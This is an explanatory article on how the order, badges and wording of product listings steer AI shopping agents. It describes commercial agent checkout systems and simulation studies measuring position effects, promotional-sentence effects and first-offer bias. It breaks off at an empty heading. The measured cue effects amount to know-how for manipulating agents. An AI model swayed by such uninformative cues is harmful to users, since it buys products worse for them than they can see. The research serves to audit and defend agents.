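# Choice-set manipulation of AI shopping and recommendation agents

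## How AI agents shop, and who arranges what they choose from

An AI shopping agent is a language model with tools for searching for products, comparing them and selecting one on a person's behalf. Some also pay for the product. The agent selects from a list of options, called its choice set, which someone other than the user has nearly always put together. Choice-set manipulation means arranging that list (its order, extra listings, badges and wording) so that the agent picks a product it would otherwise have passed over, without making the product any better for the user.

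Shops were influencing people's choices by changing the options on offer long before they could do the same to software. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of the American retailer Williams-Sonoma, which added a larger, more expensive bread maker to its range and then sold more of the old one, whose price and quality had not changed. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models have similar weaknesses, mostly by having them buy from simulated shops. The question became more practical in the second half of 2026, when Shopify, Meta and OpenAI all gave agents new ways to pay.

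### One purchase, step by step

A shopper who asks an agent for coffee beans may give a budget or a preferred roast, or may say only "coffee beans."

The agent turns the request into a search call. At Shopify, whose software runs millions of online stores, the call can go through Shop MCP, a connection open to any developer's agent. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for linking language models to outside tools. The catalogue behind Shop MCP holds more than a billion products, according to Infobae's *Shopify permite que cualquier asistente de IA compre dentro de su catálogo* (2026). The agent gets back only a short list, with few details about each product. When Search Engine Journal ran this search in October 2026, it kept the top 20 results and gave the model seven details about each: title, store, price, star rating, review count, a one-line summary and the first three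 listed features.

An agent may then look more closely at a product. Shop MCP can return fuller product details, and an agent that drives a web browser can open the store's own page. Experiments tend to leave this step out. The simulated shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) has no product pages, and the model chooses from a screenshot of eight listings. This design cannot show whether visiting the product page would undo some of the effects found in such shops.

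Next, the model reads the list together with its instructions and names one product. The arrangement of the list influences the choice at this step, before any human looks at the result.

The next steps are the cart and the buyer's approval. In Shopify's developer guide, *Build shopping into your agent*, the agent opens one checkout per merchant and completes it after the buyer confirms the total and picks a payment method. Infobae reports that Shopify also lets buyers set a weekly, monthly or total budget within which the agent pays without asking. With OpenAI's equivalent, ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

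The agent pays without receiving the shopper's card number. In ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a token, a substitute number with its own expiry date. Muse, Meta's agent, pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. If a business does not accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase.

These safeguards protect the buyer's money well but do much less against steering. A shopper who is shown one bag of coffee, a total and a card before approving learns nothing about the other 19 bags, so they can judge whether the bag is acceptable but not whether it was the best one. Shoppers may not check even that carefully. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports Meta executives' worry that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex.

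### Assistance and delegation

Guo and colleagues distinguish assistance from delegation by who makes the selection. Under assistance, the AI recommends a shortlist and the person chooses from it, while under delegation, the AI selects and the person only approves. One product can do both, and the two are easy to confuse in practice.

AI-assisted shopping involves two choice sets: the list the platform gives the model, and the shortlist the model gives the person. The shortlist can mislead even when the model does its job perfectly. Guo and colleagues show this in a mathematical model of a market with three products, where buyers overweight whichever attribute, price or quality, stands out in the pair before them. In an invented example, blender A is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $52, while blender C is worth $36 and costs $21. The buyer takes A and comes out $48 ahead. The buyer then starts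 using an assistant, and competition lowers prices slightly. The assistant truthfully shortlists the two best options: A, now $50, and a newcomer B, which is worth $80 to this buyer and costs $35. A is still the better purchase, by $50 to $45. But next to B, A's extra quality looks small and its extra price looks large. If the buyer therefore counts quality at only 70% of its worth, A seems to offer a gain of 70 − 50 = $20 and B a gain of 56 − 35 = $21. The buyer takes B and ends up $3 worse off than before using the assistant, even though A has become cheaper. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. Buyers as a group can still gain while some of them lose this way.

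Delegation removes that human distortion in the model because the model assumes the agent always selects the product with the highest true value to the user. The buyer then approves anything worth at least its price, which is fairly realistic because an approval screen requires little of the buyer. If real agents have their own distortions, delegation replaces the human distortion with theirs.

### Who controls what

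The platform, the marketplace or catalogue that answers the search, has the most control over an agent's choices. It decides which products come back and in what order, which carry a badge, and which appear because a seller paid. Shopify ranks Shop MCP's results itself. Developers can sort or filter them, but must use separate catalogue tools to replace the ranking. Amazon sells ad placements in conversations with its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and existing ad campaigns qualify automatically, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Platforms can also block agents. Amazon has blocked Muse from its retail site, and Adidas has reportedly moved to stop agents from buying on its own, as The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* notes.

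Sellers set the price, title, description and pictures of each listing, and they decide how many listings to put up. When Search Engine Journal searched Shopify's catalogue for "scented candle", one store filled all 20 places, so an agent comparing those results would have compared only that store's candles. Sellers' words reach ChatGPT more directly, because merchants send OpenAI feeds of product data and promotions, as OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explains.

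The user controls the instruction, and a more specific instruction leaves everyone else less influence over what the agent chooses. For example, "mineral sunscreen under $25 for oily skin" rules out products that "sunscreen" would allow.

The developer picks the model and writes its standing instructions, which the user normally doesn't see. In the instructions that Allouah and colleagues published for their agent, the model is a personal shopping assistant for someone who has given no particular requirements. It should judge what would suit a typical person, select one product and explain why. The instructions inside commercial agents are private. The choice of model also matters a good deal on its own. Search Engine Journal gave three Claude models identical lists for six searches, and the three never all picked the same favourite.

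The same company often fills these roles. Amazon runs the shop, builds the assistant and sells the advertising inside it. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that MIT researchers compare a shop's own agent to rented bowling shoes, because it is convenient and made for the premises but may favour the shop. Their alternative is the "bring-your-own" agent, which the user configures and takes from shop to shop. Developers of these agents may still have a commercial interest, since Shopify lets developers earn a commission on sales through Shop MCP.

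### Why tireless reading does not make an agent hard to steer

There is a reasonable case that AI agents could shop better than people do. The MIT researchers argue that people's limited time, attention and expertise leave them open to nudges and confusing prices. An agent can compare thousands of options at once without fatigue. Retailers also took the idea seriously. Allouah and colleagues cite Walmart's chief technology officer, who urged preparation for outside agents that bypass the usual merchandising and advertising cues.

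An agent reads every listing it receives, but the platform decides which ones it receives. If the platform returns twenty results from a billion products, the agent sees only a tiny fraction of them, however carefully it reads.

Agents can also have all the relevant information and still choose badly. Allouah and colleagues built sets of listings that were identical except that one had an average rating 0.1 stars higher, so there was one right answer. GPT-4o picked a wrong listing 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors. Human shoppers miss such differences because they skim, but these models had the whole set in a single screenshot, so fatigue cannot explain their errors. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and error rates fell with newer releases, so current models may well do better on this test.

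Many requests also have no right answer. If a shopper asks only for "coffee beans", no bag is the best one. The model has to assume a default customer, and when several products are decent, small factors can decide which one it picks. In Search Engine Journal's runs, Claude Opus 5 repeatedly justified its picks as "safe" for a shopper whose tastes it didn't know.

The models' consistency makes this worse. Across those six searches, Opus 5 chose its top product 89% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose its own 94% of the time. Human shoppers are swayed in different directions, so some of the effects cancel out. Copies of one model are mostly swayed the same way, so a listing change that sways the model once will probably sway it for most of the people whose agents run on it.

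### Informing an agent and manipulating it

An agent can still have reason to consider how sellers and platforms present products, because a cue (a badge, label or sentence attached to an option) can carry real information. An accurate "best seller" label reflects what other buyers chose, so an agent that knows nothing else about two similar staplers has some reason to pick the one with the label.

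Allouah and colleagues assigned their eight products to random places on the page in every trial, so a product's position carried no information about it, and any preference for the top row (a position effect) was an error. In a live shop, position can carry some information. Search Engine Journal found earlier in October that Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher, which makes first place weak evidence of popularity. But an agent that favours the top of that list is arguably counting the same evidence twice, because the list already includes the review count.

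Rewording a product listing without changing its facts is like shuffling the options, because it gives the agent no new information even if the model responds to the phrasing. Adding the true statement that a sunscreen suits oily skin does inform the agent. A workable test is whether the change could have told the agent anything about how well the product fits the user. If it couldn't and the selection still changes, the agent has been steered, whether or not anyone intended it. False claims are a separate problem because they give the agent wrong information.

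The test is harder to apply when nobody knows what a cue measures. Shopify's catalogue gave one steel water bottle 5.0 stars from 447,221 reviews. The store's own page showed 6,537 reviews, and the catalogue's record for one colour of the bottle showed 1,674 reviews and a 4.2 rating. Search Engine Journal could not determine what the largest number counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the bottle in 45 of 50 trials and quoted the largest number every time, with no tools to check it. A review count can in principle be as informative as any cue, but its value here depended entirely on the database that supplied it.

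### What companies have deployed by December 2026

Shopify opened the full version of Shop MCP on 13 October 2026. Before that, an agent could find a product in the catalogue but had to send the shopper to the store's website to pay.

Meta launched its Muse agent in the United States in September. According to *Introducing Muse* (2026), it has its own browser, fills in forms, keeps working after the user closes the app, and asks for approval before a purchase. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, arrived the same month. On 13 November, OpenAI gave them a way to pay, at first only for US subscribers to the Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Dots have spread faster than the wallet, and have been available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan since 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

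Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, introduced in May 2026 and free to all US customers, can both advise shoppers and buy for them. It compares products and writes buying guides, leaving the decision to the shopper. It can also buy an item automatically once the price drops to a level the customer has set. According to Amazon, a feature named Buy for Me handles the whole purchase for some products on other retailers' sites.

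OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, the company's first attempt at buying inside a chat, on 29 September 2025. It started with US Etsy sellers and promised to add more than a million Shopify merchants. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026. Later that month OpenAI conceded that the initial version had been too inflexible, and said merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that at Walmart, purchases completed inside ChatGPT had converted at about a third of the rate of those that sent the shopper to Walmart's site. With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent instead pays through the merchant's existing checkout.

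It is harder to tell how much buying agents do now, but they don't seem to do much. Muse had passed 10 million users by mid-November, but the delivery company DoorDash and the ride company Uber reported relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. In March, Axios judged that AI was mostly shaping what people decided to buy, and that they still made the purchase elsewhere. If that is still true, arranging the list an agent chooses from affects purchases today mostly by changing the shortlist that a person then reads.

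## How choices are measured in simulated shops

Suppose an agent picks the first listing in a real shop 40% of the time. The model may favour the first position, or the shop may rank good products first, in which case a model that judged purely on merit would often pick the top listing too. Recording more purchases in the same shop won't show which is true, because good products tend to be listed near the top. The same problem arises with badges, which good products also tend to have.

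Researchers separate the effect of a product's position from that of its quality by arranging the list at random. If chance decides which stapler goes top left, that slot holds good and bad staplers equally often over many trials, so any extra selections it gets are due to its position. Randomizing the list requires control of the shop, so most of the careful evidence comes from simulations. Four of these simulations differ widely in how much of a shopping trip they reproduce.

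### ACES: eight products on one screen

ACES, a simulated shop built by Allouah and colleagues (from Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI), simulates only the last decision of a shopping trip. The model sees a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four, and its only tool adds a product to the cart. The products are real Amazon listings from eight categories: fitness watches, iPhone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines.

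For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomizing almost everything except the products themselves. They shuffled the listings and gave between one and four of them a "Sponsored" tag, one of the rest an "Overall Pick" tag, and one that was still untagged a warning that only a few remained. They multiplied each price by a random factor, which left about two-thirds of prices between 74% and 135% of the original. They also varied the ratings, so a 4.5-star product could appear with anything from 4.1 to 4.9 stars, and varied the review counts even more.

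Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each shopped from these roughly 4,000 pages. A given stapler appeared in each of the eight positions about 60 times, which is a small sample for one product but adequate when the analysis pools 64 products.

Every page in ACES carried exactly one "Overall Pick" badge, so the study measures what a listing gains from holding the badge while its rivals lack it. It gives no direct evidence on how the same model shops when the platform endorses nothing. The researchers also excluded reasoning models and turned off optional reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly to keep the models comparable and partly because slow answers are poorly suited to live shopping.

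### Turning selections into scores

With order, tags, prices and ratings all changing at once, raw selection shares are hard to read. Allouah and colleagues fit a conditional logit, a statistical model that gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(option j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_n)]

Here U_j is option j's score, the sum of a constant for the product and weights for attributes such as a place in the top row, a badge, and each star in its rating. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) traces the formula to Luce (1959) and McFadden (1974). The formula describes a chooser who adds random noise from a particular distribution to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total.

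If three staplers, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. A plain logit model therefore picks A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. If C gets a badge worth 1 point, C's exponential rises to 2.72, the sum rises to 12.83, and the shares become 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%. The model still picks A 2.7 times as often as B. Nothing that happens to C can change that ratio, so the model cannot capture decoy effects.

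The researchers estimate the weights by finding the values that best reproduce the observed selections. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on ratings was 4.913 per star, so an extra 0.1 star adds 0.49 to the score and multiplies the odds of selection by 1.63. That would raise a product's selection rate from 10% to 15.4%, from 50% to 62%, or from 98% to 98.8%. The same increase in score can produce a large or negligible change in percentage points depending on the starting rate, so comparing such changes across experiments is risky.

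The weights can also be used to express a rating difference as a price difference. Price enters the score as a logarithm, with a weight of −1.623 for Claude Sonnet 4. To cancel the 0.49 gained from the extra 0.1 star, the seller would have to multiply the price by exp(0.4913 / 1.623), or 1.354, a rise of about 35%. Allouah and colleagues call this a price-equivalent, but they calculated it from the fitted weights, and no agent faced that trade directly.

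### ABxLab: altered pages in a working shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference) presents ABxLab, a tool that sits between an agent and a website and rewrites each page just before the agent reads it. This lets experimenters run trials on an existing site instead of building a mock-up. The experiments used OneStopMarket, a shop that other researchers had built for testing web agents.

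An ABxLab agent operates a browser by clicking, scrolling and switching tabs, and it keeps written notes. It reads the page's underlying text but sees no images. The agent starts with two product pages open and must add the best product to the cart within ten actions.

The products in each of the 50 pairs are meant to be plausible rivals. They come from the same category, their ratings differ by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one costs at most 50% more. A language model screened out titles that already contained promotional phrases. The researchers inserted one of ten sentences under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!", a claim that it was a top pick of the review site Wirecutter, a notice of free shipping, or a warning that the sale was final. They tested each pair with no sentence, with the sentence on one product, and with it on the other,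 for a total of 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500 set-ups.

Seventeen models, including reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, completed all of these trials. They then repeated them on new pairs with equal ratings, and again after ABxLab had rewritten the prices to match as well. Side experiments brought the total to more than 80,000 trials. A cue has more effect when the products differ less in other ways. GPT-4o's average response to a cue was 31 percentage points on the original pairs and 62 once ratings and prices were equal.

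Unlike ACES, ABxLab includes a human comparison. Cherep and colleagues recruited 30 people, who each made 50 decisions on the original pairs. The inserted sentences moved people's choices by 9.9 points on average. The estimates for order, rating and price were all under 10 points, and with so few participants the researchers could not distinguish them from zero. People never saw the equalised pairs, so their results are comparable only with the agents' results from the original round. In that round, most agents still responded more than people did, though the gap is much smaller than the largest agent figures suggest.

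Some of the ten sentences also change the deal. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" saves money for someone buying cookies, and a final sale removes the right to return a faulty camera. An agent that responds to these may be shopping sensibly, so an average over all ten overstates the effect of wording that leaves the deal unchanged.

### Magentic Marketplace: agents on both sides

In ACES and ABxLab, sellers are pages that cannot exchange messages with the shopping agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft simulation, gives every business its own agent. Agents in the simulation have five actions. A customer's agent searches a directory and exchanges text messages with the businesses it finds. Their agents can send back priced order proposals, and the customer's agent pays for the proposal it accepts. The fifth action fetches new messages.

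The customers and businesses are synthetic. In the larger version, 100 customers look for a meal among 300 Mexican restaurants, or for a tradesperson among 300 contractors. A smaller version has 33 customers and 99 businesses. Each customer wants one to three specific items and one or two extras, such as parking, and only some of the businesses that sell the items also offer the extras. The directory leaves out some information, so agents have to ask for it.

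Because the designers wrote the customers' wants, they can score the outcome in dollars:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the dish costs $11 on average, so the value is $22. Flautas for $10 at a restaurant with both features yield a utility of $12. Flautas for $9 at a restaurant without music yield −$9, because a partial match has a fit of 0.

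Using that measure, Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules, such as taking the cheapest restaurant that has the right menu, and with the best possible result. They also ran the market with two kinds of search. In one, the agent wrote its own queries and received results in pages of ten. In the other, it received the three best matches directly. Comparing the two shows how much an agent loses in searching and how much in choosing. Given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result, so a good part of their losses when they wrote their own queries came from the search.

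To test for order effects, the researchers used three identical businesses and varied either their positions in the search results or the order in which their proposals arrived. A shop page shows all its options at once, so it has no equivalent of arrival order. When proposals arrive one at a time, an agent that pays for the first acceptable offer may never see later ones.

The all-or-nothing scoring suits requests with firm requirements, but it fits most shopping less well because a lamp in the buyer's second-choice colour is still useful. The market is also static, so businesses don't build reputations and customers don't remember bad meals. Each result averages five runs, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in at least some of them, so its scores probably understate its ability.

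### Price-equivalent auditing: how much a cue is worth

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) gives up most of the realism to measure choices more precisely. The model sees two product cards, Left and Right, with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One card's description ends with an extra sentence. The model must say in one word which product it would recommend.

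The researchers then raise the price of the product with the sentence to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26% above its twin. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model picks the cued product half the time. The researchers estimate it by drawing a straight line between the two neighbouring steps where the share drops below 50% and finding where that line crosses 50%. For the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o's price-equivalent was 12.9%. On a $130 pair of headphones, the sentence helped the seller as much as a discount of about $17, and the buyer would not see that it had any effect.

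The audit uses six product pairs in each of two categories, headphones and coffee machines. The model answers 24 times for each pair at each of eight prices, and the cue appears equally often on each product and in each slot. Testing one cue in one category therefore takes 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the whole audit took 113,472 trials across seven models. Because the slots are balanced, a model that always picks the left-hand card scores exactly 50%, which looks like perfect indifference. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option about 97% of the time, so the researchers excluded it from comparisons between models.

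### Why a selection share near 100% says little

The price steps are needed because selection shares can't show which of two sentences has the stronger effect when GPT-4o picks both nearly every time. When the two products cost the same, GPT-4o picked the headphones with the best-seller sentence, which cited 10,000 customers, in all 144 trials. It also picked the headphones whose description ended "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" 99% of the time. But a 2% premium was enough to make GPT-4o switch away from the headphones with the serial number sentence, compared with 12.9% for those with the best-seller sentence.

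Six cues in the headphone tests won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. More trials at equal prices would not have separated them, because in a logit model even a large difference in score barely changes the probability when it is near 100%.

The two measures can also rank cues in opposite orders. "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of trials at equal prices but was worth a price difference of only 1.6%. Telling GPT-4o that nine in ten buyers keep one product, and that one in ten returns the other, won only 72% of trials but was worth 22.3%. The keep-or-return wording works less often than the stock warning, but when it works, it outweighs a much larger price gap.

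Price-equivalents can mislead because they depend on how sensitive a model is to price as well as to the cue. Buecheler and colleagues tested price sensitivity using identical products with no cue. When one product was priced 10% higher, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet chose it 1% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. Nova Micro's price-equivalent for the best-seller sentence was above 110%, the highest premium they tested. This mostly reflects its insensitivity to price, so it would be a mistake to rank it as the model most susceptible to the cue.

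The audit also casts some doubt on the exchange rates from ACES, which assume that the price weight stays the same whatever else is on the page. In the audit, GPT-4o's price weight was about −1.1 per percentage point when neither product had a cue, −0.3 with the best-seller sentence and −0.1 with the keep-or-return wording. Strong cues seem to reduce sensitivity to price as well as add to the score.

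The two sets of price-equivalents are also on different scales. The eight products on an ACES page differ, so price is one consideration among several. For GPT-4.1, a 10% price rise lowers a product's share from 10% to 8.7%. In the audit, the products are twins, so a 10% price gap decides the choice. A cue of the same strength will therefore have a price-equivalent several times larger in ACES than in the audit.

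### What the simulated shops leave out

Unlike ACES, ABxLab has product pages, and its agents usually looked at both products' pages before buying. This is only weak evidence that extra reading doesn't protect an agent, because the inserted sentence was on the product page and nothing there contradicted it.

Tests with pairs of products also offer fewer options than a real search usually returns. Cherep and colleagues tried 20 sets of three products on six models, and cues still worked, but generally less well. Claude Sonnet 4's response was 25 points, compared with 37 for pairs. The three-way test was small and used different products, so the drop only suggests that forced pairs exaggerate the effect of a single sentence in a crowded list. Both the audit and ACES also require the model to name a product, so it cannot reject all the options.

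The vague instructions probably matter most. ABxLab's instructions ask for the best product. The audit's say only that a customer wants to buy, for example, wireless headphones, which tells the model as little about the shopper as the ACES instructions do. When Cherep and colleagues gave six models a shopper with a stated priority, the models' choices followed that priority almost entirely. The published effects therefore apply to vague requests, which may well be the usual kind, and overstate the risk for a shopper who gives a budget and a purpose.

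Apart from Magentic Marketplace, whose customers are invented, none of these designs measures how much the shopper benefits from what the model selects. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes this point about the ACES results and describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues that came closer to measuring benefit, in which 2,012 people chose eBooks. A persuasive chatbot got many more of them to pick sponsored titles, but the researchers found no significant drop in how many people kept the book when offered $1 instead. Steering can therefore change what people choose without measurably hurting them, at least for cheap goods.

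All the designs except ABxLab's human trials treat the agent's pick as final. For agents that only draw up a shortlist, *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* separates the AI's weights, which determine what the person sees, from the person's own weights, which determine what they buy. ACES estimates only the AI's weights.

"First" means different things in different studies. It is a row and column in ACES, the tab already open in ABxLab, a place in the results or an arrival time in Magentic Marketplace, and the left-hand card in the audit. In shelf photographs with numbered products, the numbers usually run in the same direction as the positions, so a preference for low numbers looks like a preference for one end of the shelf. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) introduces ShelfSight, a test that separates the two preferences and compares model shoppers with purchase records.

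Large trial counts can also mislead. The audit's 113,472 trials measure precisely how a model responds to twelve particular pairs of products, but they are much weaker evidence about other pairs. For the best-seller sentence, GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 10% to beyond 26% across the six headphone pairs. Claude Sonnet's combined figure was 1.8%, although the median of its six pairs was 10%, because in a few pairs it stopped choosing the best-seller at a small price difference, which lowered the combined figure. Rewording the question moved GPT-4o's figures for the strongest cues by up to 8 points. Buecheler and colleagues therefore trust the broad ranking of cues but not the exact percentages.

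Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Allouah and colleagues tested the same products on the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and on the finished release, which replaced it during their study. With the finished release, the Fitbit Versa's selection share fell by 25 percentage points, the most-chosen office lamp was from a different brand, and a slight aversion to the top row became a preference for it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, tested in early August and late September 2025 with no new release in between, showed no significant drift. Most of the models in the four simulations date from 2024 and 2025, and the October 2026 audit tested its full set of cues on only one chat model, GPT-4o. All four teams have published their code, so the main cost of repeating the tests on the models people now use for shopping is the model calls.

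## Listing order and position on the page

Allouah and colleagues fitted a logit model to the ACES choices, with weights for position on the page as well as for badges and ratings. They estimated one weight for the top row and one for each of the first three columns. The bottom row and the fourth column are the baseline, with weights of zero.

All three models favoured the top row, with weights of 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column (1.122) and showed little preference among the other three. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the second (0.557) and third (0.416) and mildly avoided the first (−0.297). Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the first two columns and favoured those on the right.

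To see what these weights do, suppose the same stapler fills all eight places. Each copy's score is then just its row weight plus its column weight. For Claude Sonnet 4, the copy at bottom right scores 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. The copy in the top row's second column scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, with an exponential of 5.94. The eight exponentials sum to 22.02, so Claude picks the bottom-right copy 1 / 22.02 = 4.5% of the time and the other one 27.0% of the time. The same sum for every place and model gives these selection shares, where a model with no position effect would give each place 12.5%:

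| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

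No single position on the page is best for a product across all three models. The top-left corner, where a shop would normally put its first result, is by far the best position when GPT-4.1 is shopping but slightly worse than average when Claude Sonnet 4 is.

### The same products as a plain list

Agents that call a catalogue tool receive data rather than a picture of a page, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with data alone. They gave the models the eight products as a ranked list in JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. The order, prices, ratings and badges varied as before.

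Position still mattered. With identical products, Claude Sonnet 4's weights gave the first listing 30% of selections, the second and third 16% each, and the last 4%. GPT-4.1's gave the first listing 27% and each of the others between 8% and 13%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a fifth as many trials, only the third listing clearly stood out, at 22%.

The position effect therefore doesn't depend on reading a screenshot, although which positions the models favor partly does. Claude favored the middle columns in the screenshots, but in the list it favored first place by a wide margin. Telling the models to ignore position left most of the effect intact in both versions.

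Position effects can also change when the model does. An update moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's favoured row from the bottom to the top. If the products were identical, the top row would get 48% of selections under the preview's position weights and 64% under the finished release's. The release's top-row weight then nearly doubled, from 0.344 to 0.659, between August and late September 2025, with no announced change to the model.

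Not every test finds effects this large. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the order of five hotels. Across all models combined, the second hotel on the list was recommended 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often. Most models were close to neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first position by about 26 points. The same model always chose the better-rated listing in ACES's rating test, so it seems a model can reliably pick the better option when there is one and still be strongly influenced by order when there isn't. The hotel audit could not separate the effect of a hotel's position from that of its letter label.

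### Order between browser tabs

ABxLab tests a different kind of order. Its agent starts on one product's page, in the right-hand tab, and has to switch to the left-hand tab to see the other product. Cherep and colleagues measured how much more often an agent picks a product because it saw that product first. A negative number means that it favours the second one. The table gives the effect in percentage points for a selection of their 17 models, in each round of the experiment:

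| | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| o3 | +13.4 | −1.2 | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | +4.0 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano bought the first product it saw, almost regardless of what it was. Once the products became harder to tell apart, most of the other models favoured the one they saw second. This preference was significant in 12 of the 17 models when ratings were equal, and in the same 12 when prices were equal too. GPT-5, o3 and the two Llama 4 models showed no significant order effect in either case.

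It is not clear why the second-viewed product has an advantage. The agent read it most recently, and it is in the left-hand tab, which comes first in the list of open tabs that the agent receives. The agent is also already on that page when it finishes reading, so buying the other product takes an extra step, and the agent's instructions tell it to avoid unnecessary actions. ABxLab's design cannot separate these three explanations. In the smaller test with three products, five of six models, including GPT-5 and o3, significantly penalised the first product in the list, by 21 to 37 points, so those two are not immune to order in general.

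On the same original pairs, order had no significant effect on people or on 13 of the 17 models, so the contrast between people's 4 points and GPT-4.1 Nano's 89 does not extend to most models. Order does sometimes affect people. Cherep and colleagues cite human experiments in which the first of two items had an advantage of around 30%, and others in which the last did better.

Position in a long list may even affect people more than agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared language-model agents with people who had chosen among 48 songs in random order, and found a stronger position effect in the people. This is probably because people don't read all 48 titles. An agent reads them all, so its sensitivity to order must have another cause.

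### The first offer to arrive

In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues found that appearing first in the search results had a very different effect for a business than making the first offer.

Position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose the three identical businesses about equally often. The small open model Qwen3-4B picked the last one listed 57% of the time among restaurants and 67% among contractors.

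Arrival order affected every model's choices. The first proposal won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the fastest business had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time. The most balanced result was GPT-4.1's choice of contractors, where the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. These ratios are unstable when the third proposal's share is close to zero, so "nearly always takes the first" is a better summary than any particular multiple.

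Agents see the search results all at once but not the proposals, so accepting the first proposal is closer to stopping early than to favouring a position. A vague request cannot explain it either, because the agents' instructions were to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, and an agent cannot know it has found the lowest price after one offer.

Taking the first offer did not harm customers in this test, since the three businesses were identical, but it may well have harmed them in another. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They attribute the drop to longer lists bringing in more poorly matched businesses, some of which reply early and get the order. They did not test that explanation separately,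 and the same models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

This effect cannot occur in catalogue searches, but researchers have started to screen for it anyway. *PriceBench* (2026), which measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, tests models for the first-proposal effect. It draws no conclusions about the preferences of models that fail, because their choices may reflect only the order of the options.

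### What first place is worth in money

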